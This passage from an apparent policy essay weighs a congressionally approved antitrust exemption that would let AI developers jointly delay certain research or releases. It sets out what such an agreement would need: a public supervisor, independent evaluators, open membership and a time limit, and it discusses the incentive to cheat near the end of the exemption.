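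The best argument for an agreement, at least in principle, is that a multinational one could restrain companies even in countries with no AI law. A government can tax foreign companies' sales within its borders, but it cannot easily control their research abroad. The four developers in the subscribers' lawsuit are all American, however, so Congress could impose on them almost anything they might agree to. An exemption would add the most if it brought in developers that American law could not bind. Even then, companies outside the agreement could undo much of the restraint.

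Companies can also act faster than legislators. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) examined fifty older mechanisms of control, including referees and bank supervision, and found that almost all began when one party adopted one rule without waiting for the others. Bank supervision began as an agreement among banks and later became law. An agreement among developers could likewise be a first step towards regulation. But a list of surviving mechanisms is little evidence of how many voluntary ones failed, or how many delayed a law that would have worked better.

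### What a permitted agreement would need

If Congress did grant an exemption, the agreement should limit particular kinds of research or release and leave each developer to set its own prices and sales. Users would wait longer for new models, but developers would still compete to sell them the existing ones. Any safety requirement should be a minimum, so that members could not agree to hold back better safeguards, as the German carmakers did. The exemption should protect only what the supervisor has approved, and customers should be able to sue over anything else.

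A public supervisor would need to see the evidence, attend the developers' meetings and decide when the restraint starts and stops. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that independent evaluators can currently examine what developers do and warn about it, but cannot stop it. The supervisor would also need secure funding. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with a contract that large may hesitate to upset its client. Developers could instead pay compulsory fees to a public body and have no power to choose or dismiss their examiners.

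Membership should be open to any developer, foreign or domestic, that accepts the limits. Members should not be able to set an entry fee, demand audits that only large companies can afford, or persuade chip makers and cloud providers to refuse service to outsiders. Open membership would weaken Ferguson's objection, though compliance could still burden small companies most.

The exemption should also expire unless the supervisor finds that the delay is still reducing the danger. The best length depends on how fast defences improve, which nobody can know in advance, so Congress could grant a year or two at first and require published evidence for each renewal.

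If an exemption has a fixed end date, a developer has little future cooperation to lose by cheating near the end. Its rivals, expecting this, have less reason to keep their own promises even earlier. A short exemption therefore cannot depend on the threat of renewed competition to hold the agreement together. Until the exemption ends, the supervisor would need the power to fine a developer that cheats or to block the release of its model.
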